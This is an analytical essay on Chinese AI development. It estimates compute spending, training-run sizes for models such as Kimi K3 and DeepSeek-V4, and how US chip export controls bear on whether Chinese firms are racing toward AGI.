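The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be used for training more often than chips at home because many of them are advanced Nvidia models. Renting the 1.03 million H100e in ChinaTalk's supply-side count for a year at $2 an hour would cost

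1.03 million × 8,760 × $2 = about $18 billion.

If half of that was for frontier development, it would add $9 billion to the middle estimate. But Chinese companies may own some of these data centers, in which case the capex figures could already include the equipment in them.

The table also counts a server's whole price in 2026, even if the company uses it for years. Counting only the chip time used for training gives a much smaller number. ChinaTalk's 298 million training hours would cost $450–900 million at Denain and Wu's prices. Even if the true number of hours is several times higher, as the start-ups' filings suggest, a year of training would cost only a few billion dollars.

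OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to R&D again, OpenAI alone would spend $25 billion on R&D compute, more than the middle estimate for all the leading Chinese companies combined, excluding rented chips. This comparison probably overstates China's relative spending, because OpenAI mostly pays for a year of use, while the Chinese figure covers equipment that will last for years.

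### Why a low share can go with a high ambition

We would expect training to take a larger share of spending if China is racing to AGI than if it is pursuing diffusion. A training share of a quarter looks more like diffusion, but the difference between that and OpenAI's share of one half is within the uncertainty of the estimates. Even a reliable figure of 25% would be weak evidence against a race to AGI, because serving users can help a developer reach AGI.

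The simplest reason to serve users is that it brings in money. In July–September 2026, the adjusted profit of Alibaba's cloud unit equalled 84% of the loss at its AI laboratory unit. A developer that reserved all its chips for training would have to find that money elsewhere, which would be difficult for companies whose investors already worry about their cash flow. This reason has applied less to ByteDance so far. Volcano Engine's original 2026 target for revenue from selling access to models was just over 10 billion yuan, about 5% of what ByteDance planned in May to spend on AI. Volcano Engine has since raised the target, and ByteDance can also earn money from AI through its own apps.

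Inference also produces training data. Developers can learn from users' questions and corrections, and they can use one model's answers to train another, which is called distillation. The inference for distillation may happen on another company's chips. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. Claude produced those answers on chips from Anthropic's suppliers, so Chinese computing totals don't include that computing, although it may have improved a Chinese model.

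Reinforcement learning blurs the line further. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Every attempt is inference. Suppose the model writes a million tokens of attempts and then learns from all of them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes about six. But chips are much less efficient at writing. If they reach 5% of their peak speed when writing and 30% when learning, the chip time divides as follows:

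writing : learning = 2 ÷ 0.05 : 6 ÷ 0.30 = 40 : 20.

Two-thirds of the chip time in this training run goes to inference. The efficiency figures are only illustrative, but Denain and Wu also assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for ordinary training. The H20 can handle the inference fairly well because it has strong memory. A developer with a large stock of "inference chips" might therefore be using them for a lot of training, perhaps at night, when fewer people use its chatbot.

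The training share can also fall while training stays the same or grows. ChinaTalk modelled what would happen if inference increased fivefold in 2026 and the training pool stayed at 128,000 H100e. Training's share would fall from 23% to about 6%. If developers doubled their training, the share would still fall to about 11%. The amount of computing a developer puts into its largest models is more useful than training's share for judging whether it is pursuing AGI.

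## The size of Chinese frontier training runs

The largest Chinese training runs with usable estimates used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. xAI used roughly 16 times as much for Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. ByteDance was working on a much larger model in August 2026, but there has been little news of it since.

### How to measure a run

During training, the computer does about six operations per token for each parameter it uses. Two go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to adjust the parameter. So

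training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The word "active" matters because the largest Chinese models are mixtures of experts. Most of the parameters in such a model are in separate blocks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts in each layer and picks six for each token, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active for any one token. Headlines usually give the total, which determines how much memory the model needs, but the amount of computing depends on the active number.

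The formula is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that it omits some of the model's internal computation and the communication between chips. The formula also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a convenient test because DeepSeek published both the inputs to the formula and the chip time. The model has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

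6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Each chip therefore did about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a third of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. (DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, and the rate is about a sixth of the chip's peak in that format.) A third is a believable rate for a well-run cluster. But if DeepSeek had used 50% more hours than it reported, as ChinaTalk assumes, the rate would be 22%, which is also believable. The check therefore rules out a very large understatement of the hours, but not one of that size.

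The famous cost of under $6 million comes from multiplying those hours by a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying a cluster. If V3's final run took 10–23% of the computing for research and development, the range found at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the total computing would have cost $24–56 million.

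### The largest runs since DeepSeek-V3

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | over 1 trillion | not published | 36 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
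| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3.8-Max | by August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

The compute figures in the table come from the formula, except the one for Qwen3-Max, which is a speculative estimate by Epoch AI. The token count for Qwen3-Max comes from Alibaba Cloud, and the parameter count for Qwen3.8-Max comes from Qwen.

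Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used to train Kimi K3, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat, and estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the formula gives. The formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 20 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10²⁵ for 50 trillion. Moonshot used 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*. If each chip worked as fast as DeepSeek's H800s did on V3, the run took about 39 days.

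Alibaba's newest model, Qwen4-Max, may have needed less computing to train than its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max. Both have 2.4 trillion main parameters, but Qwen4-Max uses a quarter fewer of them at a time. It also has 328 billion "N-gram" parameters, which store the results of common calculations so that the model needn't repeat them, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026). Alibaba would have had to train Qwen4-Max on about 48 trillion tokens to match the computing Qwen3.8-Max probably took.

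DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model activates at most 16 billion parameters, a third as many as V4-Pro, yet the two perform about equally well before fine-tuning, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). DeepSeek attributes this partly to better selection of training data. Chinese models can therefore improve a good deal while training runs stay the same size, so run size is a poor guide to quality.

### ByteDance's gamble

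*字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (陈 and 高, 2026) reported on 6 August 2026 that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, but that the plan was at an early stage and ByteDance might never release the model. The next day, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was already pre-training a model of up to 10 trillion parameters. According to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *From TikTok to Frontier AI*, Reuters couldn't verify this, and ByteDance hadn't settled the final size. The two reports are probably about the same project, since Chinese accounts of both name Xiang Liang as the leader.

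The last public news of the project seems to be TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026), a 20 August report on the restructuring of ByteDance's AI research division, Seed. Pre-training was in its early phase in August and can take three to six months, so it could finish as late as February 2027. The lack of news since August therefore doesn't mean that the run failed.

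Nobody outside ByteDance knows how many parameters are active, but the other models allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen4-Max use about 3% of their parameters for each token, and Kimi K3 uses 3.7%. At those rates, a 10-trillion-parameter model would have 300–370 billion active parameters, and training it on 35 trillion tokens would take 6–8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A bigger model also benefits from more data. If ByteDance increased the tokens in proportion to the parameters, it would need about 125 trillion, and the run would take

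2.2 × 10²⁵ × (10 ÷ 2.8)² = about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

ByteDance may not be able to find so much good text. 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026) questions the plan, noting that Epoch AI has estimated that people have published only about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text worldwide. ByteDance's run could therefore be three to thirteen times the size of Kimi K3's, or smaller still if it settles on 5 trillion parameters.

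### American runs

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold became common shorthand for a frontier model after a 2023 US executive order used it to trigger reporting requirements. Cunningham warns that it is less useful now that mixture-of-experts models need less compute.

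Epoch AI's estimates for American models, compared with the formula's result for Kimi K3, are:

| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 16 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3 |

The last two estimates are speculative and more than a year old, and there don't seem to be any public compute estimates for the leading American models of 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* cites industry estimates of about 8 trillion total parameters for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and about 5 trillion for Fable 5, but these totals are little help in estimating compute without the number of active parameters.

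Epoch AI found that the compute used in the world's largest training run was growing about 4.6-fold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 3, the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, more than 200 times the compute used to train Kimi K3. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could complete a run of almost that size in 90 days, but that doesn't mean anyone has done one.

GPT-5 complicates the comparison, because OpenAI is openly trying to build AGI, yet GPT-5 took much less computing to train than Grok 3. Even a company with plenty of chips can sensibly choose a modest final training run if its researchers think experiments or reinforcement learning will improve the model more.

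### Training on Chinese chips

Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 AI chips made by Chinese companies. Cunningham tested the claim by calculating how long the training run should have taken.

Meituan said its chips had less memory than the H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's newer Ascend chips, which have at least 112, and suggests Meituan used the older 910B, which has 64, or something similar. Cunningham assumed that the chips reached 30% of their peak speed, the rate Huawei has reported for a smaller run, and lost further time to failures and restarts. On those assumptions, the training run takes about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days for 50,000 chips.

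Cunningham concludes that the claim is feasible and consistent with Meituan's other disclosures. But Meituan hasn't published the run's length, failure rate or utilisation, so outsiders can't tell how efficient it was. Cunningham's figures imply that each chip did about 7 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, a fifth of what DeepSeek got from each H800, so Meituan's 50,000 chips did the work of about 10,000 H800s. The finished model is competent, but it scores well below the leaders in independent tests.

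Alibaba doesn't seem to have said how many T-Head chips it is using to train its next Qwen model, or for which stage of training. The stage matters because pre-training is much more demanding than fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips in training V4, but they could have been used for any of these stages. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs. T-Head's position should improve, since 王 reports that in the first quarter of 2027 it plans to start mass production of a chip three times as fast as its current one.

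For now, Chinese chips trail Nvidia's by much more in training than in serving users. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about three times as much inference as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but eight to ten times as much training. 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while the same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five.

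Cunningham estimates that developing a model like Kimi K3, including experiments, would take 50,000–100,000 of Huawei's 950-series chips for much of a year. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would have more than enough chips, but DeepSeek intends to use them for serving users. A shortage of Nvidia chips will soon be a poor explanation for a big Chinese company not training a model like Kimi K3, though it is still a good explanation for not training one ten times larger.

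### How far behind the models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, allowing for how difficult each benchmark is. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The most recent estimate of the gap is from July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used preliminary test results to calculate a score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. American models had passed that level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Comparing the two countries' trend lines gives a gap of 6.1 months. Developers in both countries have released stronger models since then, so the gap may have changed.

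How far behind Kimi K3 appears depends a lot on the test. It was only about a month and a half behind on an index that gives more weight to agents and short coding tasks, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

The gap also seems larger looking forward than looking back. American companies may be holding back their best models, and scaling01 projects that Chinese models won't match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, until about March 2027, 11 months later. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff in mid-2026 that the company's language models had fallen further behind the foreign leaders, according to 钛媒体.

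### Keeping up with less computing

Developers can follow the frontier for much less than it costs to lead it, so a gap of about half a year doesn't mean that Chinese developers spend nearly as much as American ones. In the spring of 2025, DeepSeek-V3 scored 137 on Epoch AI's index and xAI's Grok 3 scored 139, although Grok 3 took about 100 times as much computing power to train. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was inefficient for its size, so this is an extreme case.

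Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might compete. One way is to invent better methods. The essay argues that this is unlikely to favour the poorer developer, because testing new ideas also takes a lot of computing power and richer companies can pay researchers more.

Copying the leaders is more promising. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers built their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's model, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used. Followers can learn from published papers, from researchers who change jobs, and from seeing that something is possible. But leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

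Distillation probably saves the most compute. DeepSeek passed much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models using only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 97% for R1. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Distilled models can also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and leading companies can limit distillation by keeping their strongest models private.

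A calculation shows how these savings add up for a developer that is content to stay seven months behind. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third every year, and distillation cuts it to a third again. (Both figures are assumptions.) Meanwhile the leader's largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, so by the time the follower catches up with one model, the leader has moved on to a bigger one. The leader's newest run is then larger than the follower's by a factor of

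3^(7/12) × 3 × 4.6^(7/12) = 1.9 × 3 × 2.4 = about 14.

A follower could thus stay a steady seven months behind the leader with training runs a fourteenth of the size. Overtaking the leader would be harder, because a follower can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet.

Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, made much the same argument to the Seed team in July 2026. According to 陈 and 高, he opposed distillation because it could bring ByteDance closer and closer to Claude but could rarely put it ahead. He said he could accept weaker models for a while, and he wanted Seed to build a more fundamental advantage in AGI.

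### What the runs show about ambition

Money doesn't seem to limit the size of these runs. At $2 per chip-hour and V3's efficiency, Kimi K3's final run would have cost about $37 million. ByteDance's would cost roughly $110 million to $470 million at 10 trillion parameters, less than 2% of the $29 billion it planned in May to spend on AI this year. The experiments behind such a model cost several times more than the final run, but the largest companies could afford those too.

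Chips are a tighter limit, though perhaps not tight enough to explain the size of training runs so far. Under Cunningham's assumptions about utilisation and lost time, Huawei's site at Horinger could complete a run of 0.8–1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, about four to six times as large as Kimi K3's. There is no public sign that the state has asked Huawei to lend the site to a leading developer.

The runs also show differences between the companies that their capex doesn't. Alibaba's quarterly spending on equipment is about twice the $3.5 billion that Moonshot raised in its latest funding round, yet Alibaba's largest models have probably taken no more computing than Moonshot's Kimi K3. A run on 20,000 Nvidia chips may have been close to the most Moonshot could manage, as one would expect of a company whose founder calls AGI the only thing worth doing. Alibaba seems more interested in having a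 competitive model, and in making it cheaper rather than bigger. It may also be using more of its computing for experiments, which the formula doesn't count.

Meituan, a delivery company, used 50,000 chips for a month on a training run to improve its own services, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer much evidence that a developer is pursuing AGI.

ByteDance's project is the best evidence of a Chinese company trying to lead. A developer that only wanted to stay close could have distilled Claude for much less, an option Zhang turned down. But the project also had a commercial motive. Seed's February model had made little impression, and Z.ai and Moonshot had moved ahead in coding, the most lucrative use of language models at the time. According to 陈 and 高, this was one reason ByteDance considered jumping to a model several times the size of its rivals', a plan that one person close to Seed compared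 to gambling. A company desperate to win back programmers might do the same. A commercial motive would be a weaker explanation if the model disappointed customers and ByteDance went on to train a bigger one anyway.

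## Tests of constraint against lower ambition

Chinese companies would probably have spent more on AI in 2025 and 2026 if they could have bought more chips. But American companies were already spending about six times as much as Chinese companies in 2020, two years before the chip controls began. And when chips were short, Alibaba and Tencent seem to have wanted more of them largely for their customers.

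The most useful evidence comes from times when a limit on AI spending changed. Economists call such a change a natural experiment if its causes are unrelated to the people being studied. American chip rules come fairly close because Tencent doesn't choose them. If its spending changes after a new rule, that may show what the rule was preventing. But Washington tightens the rules partly because Chinese AI is improving, and other things often change at the same time.

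### Four limits

A company may spend less than it wants because it lacks chips, capital or electric power. In the simplest model, whichever runs out first sets the total:

spending = the smallest of (desired spending, chips, capital, power), all in dollars.

Suppose a company wants to spend $30 billion and can raise $25 billion, but can find only $15 billion worth of chips and related equipment to buy, so it spends $15 billion. It would spend $20 billion if another $5 billion worth of chips became available, but raising more capital wouldn't change its spending. Real companies are a bit less constrained because they can buy slower chips or pay smugglers.

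The fourth limit, demand from paying customers, differs from the others because it affects how much a company wants to spend. A company racing to build AGI would buy chips even if its customers wouldn't pay for them, as long as it could fund them, while a company that only sells AI would have no reason to. So if weak demand is holding spending down, that is evidence against a race.

Electricity is the easiest limit to rule out. The investment firm William Blair doesn't consider it a binding constraint in China, although cooling the chips is a problem. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) reports a similar view from the Chinese investment bank CICC, which contrasted China's shortage of computing with America's need for electricity.

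Capital limits some companies much more than others. American venture capitalists put $175 billion into AI in 2025, nearly 30 times as much as their Chinese counterparts, according to CICC. This gap matters most for start-ups. ByteDance, by contrast, planned to pay for most of its 2026 spending out of the roughly $50 billion it earned in 2025, according to Aesop Academy (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

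In Fortune (2026), the angel investor Jun Xu argues that demand is the real problem, because the market for AI depends on what white-collar workers cost, and Chinese salaries are much lower. For example, a tool that saves a tenth of an office worker's time is worth up to $8,000 a year if the worker costs $80,000, but at most $2,000 if the worker costs $20,000. The chips needed to run it are no cheaper in China. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* also points to weaker demand at home, since a leading Chinese supplier of AI infrastructure gets most of its additional orders from abroad. But a chip shortage would also reduce the supplier's Chinese orders, because data centers need chips and other equipment together.

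Alibaba's experience, by contrast, suggests that chip supply limited it more than demand did. In 2024, Wu said that each new server was running at full capacity almost as soon as Alibaba switched it on, according to a Financial Times article that OODA Loop reproduces. Alibaba had paid for some of this demand itself, because just under half of the $800 million it invested in Moonshot that February came as vouchers for its own cloud. By late 2026, though, it was cutting its sales forecast because of chip supply.

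### Before and after October 2022

If the chip controls explained the spending gap, the gap should have been small before they began. It wasn't.

| Period | American capex ÷ Chinese capex | Chinese companies counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | Seven, without ByteDance |
| First half of 2024 | 15 | Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu |
| 2024 | 10 | Seven, without ByteDance |
| 2026 | 10 | Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu |
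| 2026 | 5.6 | Moody's total, probably with ByteDance |

The ratios for 2020 and all of 2024 come from Jinduan Research Institute, a Chinese blog that ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* summarises in English. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, warns that articles of this kind often give no sources. For the first half of 2024, GZERO Media puts the three Chinese companies' spending at about $7 billion, and BTW Media puts their American counterparts' at $106 billion. The 2026 ratio of 10 uses the earlier rough estimates for the three Chinese companies and the four American companies' own forecasts.

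Assuming the gap between American and Chinese spending wouldn't have narrowed without the controls, they caused at most its growth from sixfold to tenfold. If they caused all of that growth, Chinese companies would have spent about two-thirds more in 2024 without them (10/6 ≈ 1.67), and American companies would still have spent six times as much.

Hardly anyone was buying equipment for AGI in 2020, so the spending gap between American and Chinese companies that year isn't evidence of low Chinese ambition. The American companies were much larger, and that difference in size still explains much of the gap in 2026.

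The controls may not have caused the widening either. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Over the next two years, they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position and imposed new rules on data, games and other internet businesses. Companies that feared more of this had a reason to invest less, with or without chip controls. In late 2025, Reuters still described these companies as bruised by the crackdown.

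It isn't clear how much the crackdown affected spending on data centers. City News Service's *Chinese tech firms up spending on cloud centers* (2021) reported that Tencent and Baidu were spending more on them in the middle of the crackdown, and that China's cloud market had grown 54% in a year. If the crackdown had pushed spending unusually low by 2022, a comparison with later years would miss some of the damage from the controls, because spending would also have been recovering from the crackdown.

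An even bigger complication is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the controls began. Economists often estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes in two places, assuming both would have changed alike without the policy. That assumption fails here because American companies suddenly had a mass market for AI, while ChatGPT wasn't available in China and Chinese chatbots didn't spread widely until DeepSeek's success in January 2025, according to Goldman Sachs. The gap would probably have widened even if Nvidia had been free to sell China anything.

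Chinese spending also rose quickly after Washington tightened its chip export controls in October 2023. Tencent's capex more than tripled from $3.4 billion in 2023 to $10.7 billion in 2024, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates*. Spending rose partly because the controls still allowed weaker chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that about a million Nvidia GPUs legally reached China in 2024.

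The before-and-after comparison is fairly strong evidence that the controls alone don't explain the gap. It is much weaker evidence about whether China is pursuing AGI, because differences in size, regulation and the timing of demand could produce the same numbers.

### How many chips money could buy

By 2026 the case that chip supply was limiting spending was much stronger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Chinese companies spend little because they can't get large numbers of AI chips. He made this argument in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025, citing a Goldman Sachs forecast that the big Chinese companies' capex would stay largely flat through 2027. Moody's now expects Chinese capex to more than double in 2026 alone, so either chip supply improved or spending depended on it less than McGuire thought.

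A study by Epoch AI shows how little Huawei can add. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million H100e for Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM):

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind, probably made in China |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
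| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make the equivalent of around 1 million Nvidia H100 chips a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers gave it, which would cost more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. T-Head and other Chinese chip designers add to the supply of AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

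These numbers allow a rough check on how much spending Huawei's chips could absorb. At the estimated cost of Huawei's Horinger site, turning the whole of its 2026 output into working data centers would cost

880,000 × $79,000 = about $70 billion.

That is half of what Moody's expects Chinese companies to spend in 2026, and less than a tenth of the American total. Chinese companies could offer more money, but in the short run this would mostly raise prices. They couldn't have matched American spending with domestic chips however much they wanted AGI. This strongly favours the view that chips limit total spending. It also means slow growth in 2027 and 2028 would be poor evidence of low ambition.

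A shortage is a weaker explanation for how companies use the chips they have. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output would be 88,000 H100e, more than all of Horinger and enough for a training run several times as large as Kimi K3's. The best counterargument is that Huawei's chips are hard to train on. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan's later success with Chinese chips weakens this argument, at least for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP.

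### When access to chips changed

Tencent is the clearest case of a company spending less than it had planned. In March 2025 it said capex would be a "low teens" percentage of revenue for the year, but in July–September the figure was about 7%. Spending fell by almost a third in one quarter, according to KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter*. Managers blamed a change in the supply of AI chips and denied any change of strategy, as Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reports.

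Lau said that when chips were short, Tencent put its own needs ahead of renting chips to cloud customers, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*. Tencent also said it already had enough GPUs for its own needs, so the next batch would have gone mostly to cloud customers. The episode is good evidence that chips limited Tencent's total spending. But because a company trying to build AGI rarely has enough GPUs, it moderately favours cloud revenue over a race to AGI as the reason Tencent wanted more.

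But Lau had a reason to sound relaxed, because an analyst had just asked whether Tencent's AI investment was too timid, according to Sun. Tencent's capex was more than six times as high a year later, so its idea of "enough" may have changed. Easier chip supply could also explain part of the increase. According to 第一财经, Mitchell said in November 2026 that domestic chips were processing far more tokens than Tencent had imagined a year earlier, and that Tencent kept adding capacity from Chinese suppliers.

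The times when Washington loosened its chip export rules should be even more informative, because if China is racing to build AGI, the extra chips would go quickly into larger training runs. But each case has a complication.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered large numbers of H20s before the US government froze sales in April 2025, according to Blablová and Rahman. The orders show that these companies wanted chips, but they barely help to distinguish constraint from lower ambition, because the H20 is much better at running models for users than at training them.

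The H200 would have been a much better test because it is good at training. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed Nvidia to sell China up to half as many H200s as it sold to American customers. McGuire calculated that importing 3 million in one year would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until at least 2028. William Blair says the prospect of H200 sales was already speeding up capex, partly because companies were moving from renting chips to owning them. But that move doesn't necessarily add computing power, and Beijing reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases. The large shipments needed to test whether China is racing toward AGI don't seem to have happened.

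Southeast Asia comes closest to a real loosening of the chip constraint. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip limits, and many Chinese companies rushed to build in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Asia Times. They had about a year before Washington issued guidance, on 31 May 2026, that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences too. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in the region, so at least some of the extra chips went into training.

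This is moderate evidence that both companies wanted more training capacity than they could get at home, but weaker evidence of a race. Chinese limits on exporting user data make overseas chips awkward for serving Chinese users, so companies would tend to use those chips for training whatever their goals. The largest Chinese training runs with usable estimates also stayed at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although ByteDance's unfinished model may exceed that.

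Another test is to compare companies that faced the same export controls. ByteDance spent about $25 billion in 2025, according to Aesop Academy, while Tencent spent slightly more than the $10.7 billion it had spent in 2024. These sums were about half of ByteDance's profit and roughly 30% of Tencent's. Since the controls were the same, something else must explain the difference. It could be ambition, but ByteDance also had a more popular chatbot to run, and its large foreign business may have helped it find chips abroad.

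### The November 2026 rule

The rule of 19 November 2026 is the cleanest test so far because it came suddenly and two of the largest buyers had to answer questions about it within days.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

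12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s.

Moonshot used 20,000 Nvidia chips to train Kimi K3, so almost any serious training run would exceed the limit. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

**Tencent** expected the rule to slow its training but not to affect its services. Lau said that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Mitchell saw no effect on the cloud business, which mostly runs finished models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Tencent still expected to spend at close to its peak rate through 2027 even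 though its training would slow, which suggests that most of the budget was never for training. This is moderate evidence for the diffusion reading, although long-term contracts may also have made the budget hard to cut.

A company racing to build AGI might have moved its Chinese chips from services to training, even if that made customers unhappy. Lau didn't mention any such plan, possibly because he thinks Chinese chips can't yet replace Nvidia's for training.

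**Alibaba** changed its plans more. In September it announced a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032, as China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026) reported. Two months later, Wu said the company might lower this target and its capex, and would invest more actively in Chinese chips and their suppliers, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*.

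The old target clearly depended on a lot of foreign chips, a huge expansion of Chinese production, or both. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, filling 20 gigawatts with AI chips would take about 9.5 million H100e, nearly 11 times Huawei's output for 2026. (Alibaba would use some of the power for ordinary servers and cooling.)

Wu also cut next year's forecast for cloud growth from 50% to 30–45%. Alibaba's cloud unit brings in about 61 billion yuan a quarter, so the slower growth would cost it 12–49 billion yuan of revenue over a year. This is strong evidence that chips, not customers or cash, limit Alibaba's spending. But it doesn't show what Alibaba wants the chips for, since a cloud company with no interest in AGI would have reacted the same way.

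Alibaba's division of its chips before the rule offers some evidence. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of the Qwen models, said in January 2026 that daily demand took up the vast majority of the company's computing power, while American laboratories put huge resources into next-generation research. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) presents this as a result of scarcity, and it partly is. It also reflects a choice, because Alibaba could have limited its services to protect research. Lin seems to have wanted more computing power for research than the company would give him. This slightly favours the diffusion reading for Alibaba, but the evidence is weak because users' payments help fund the research.

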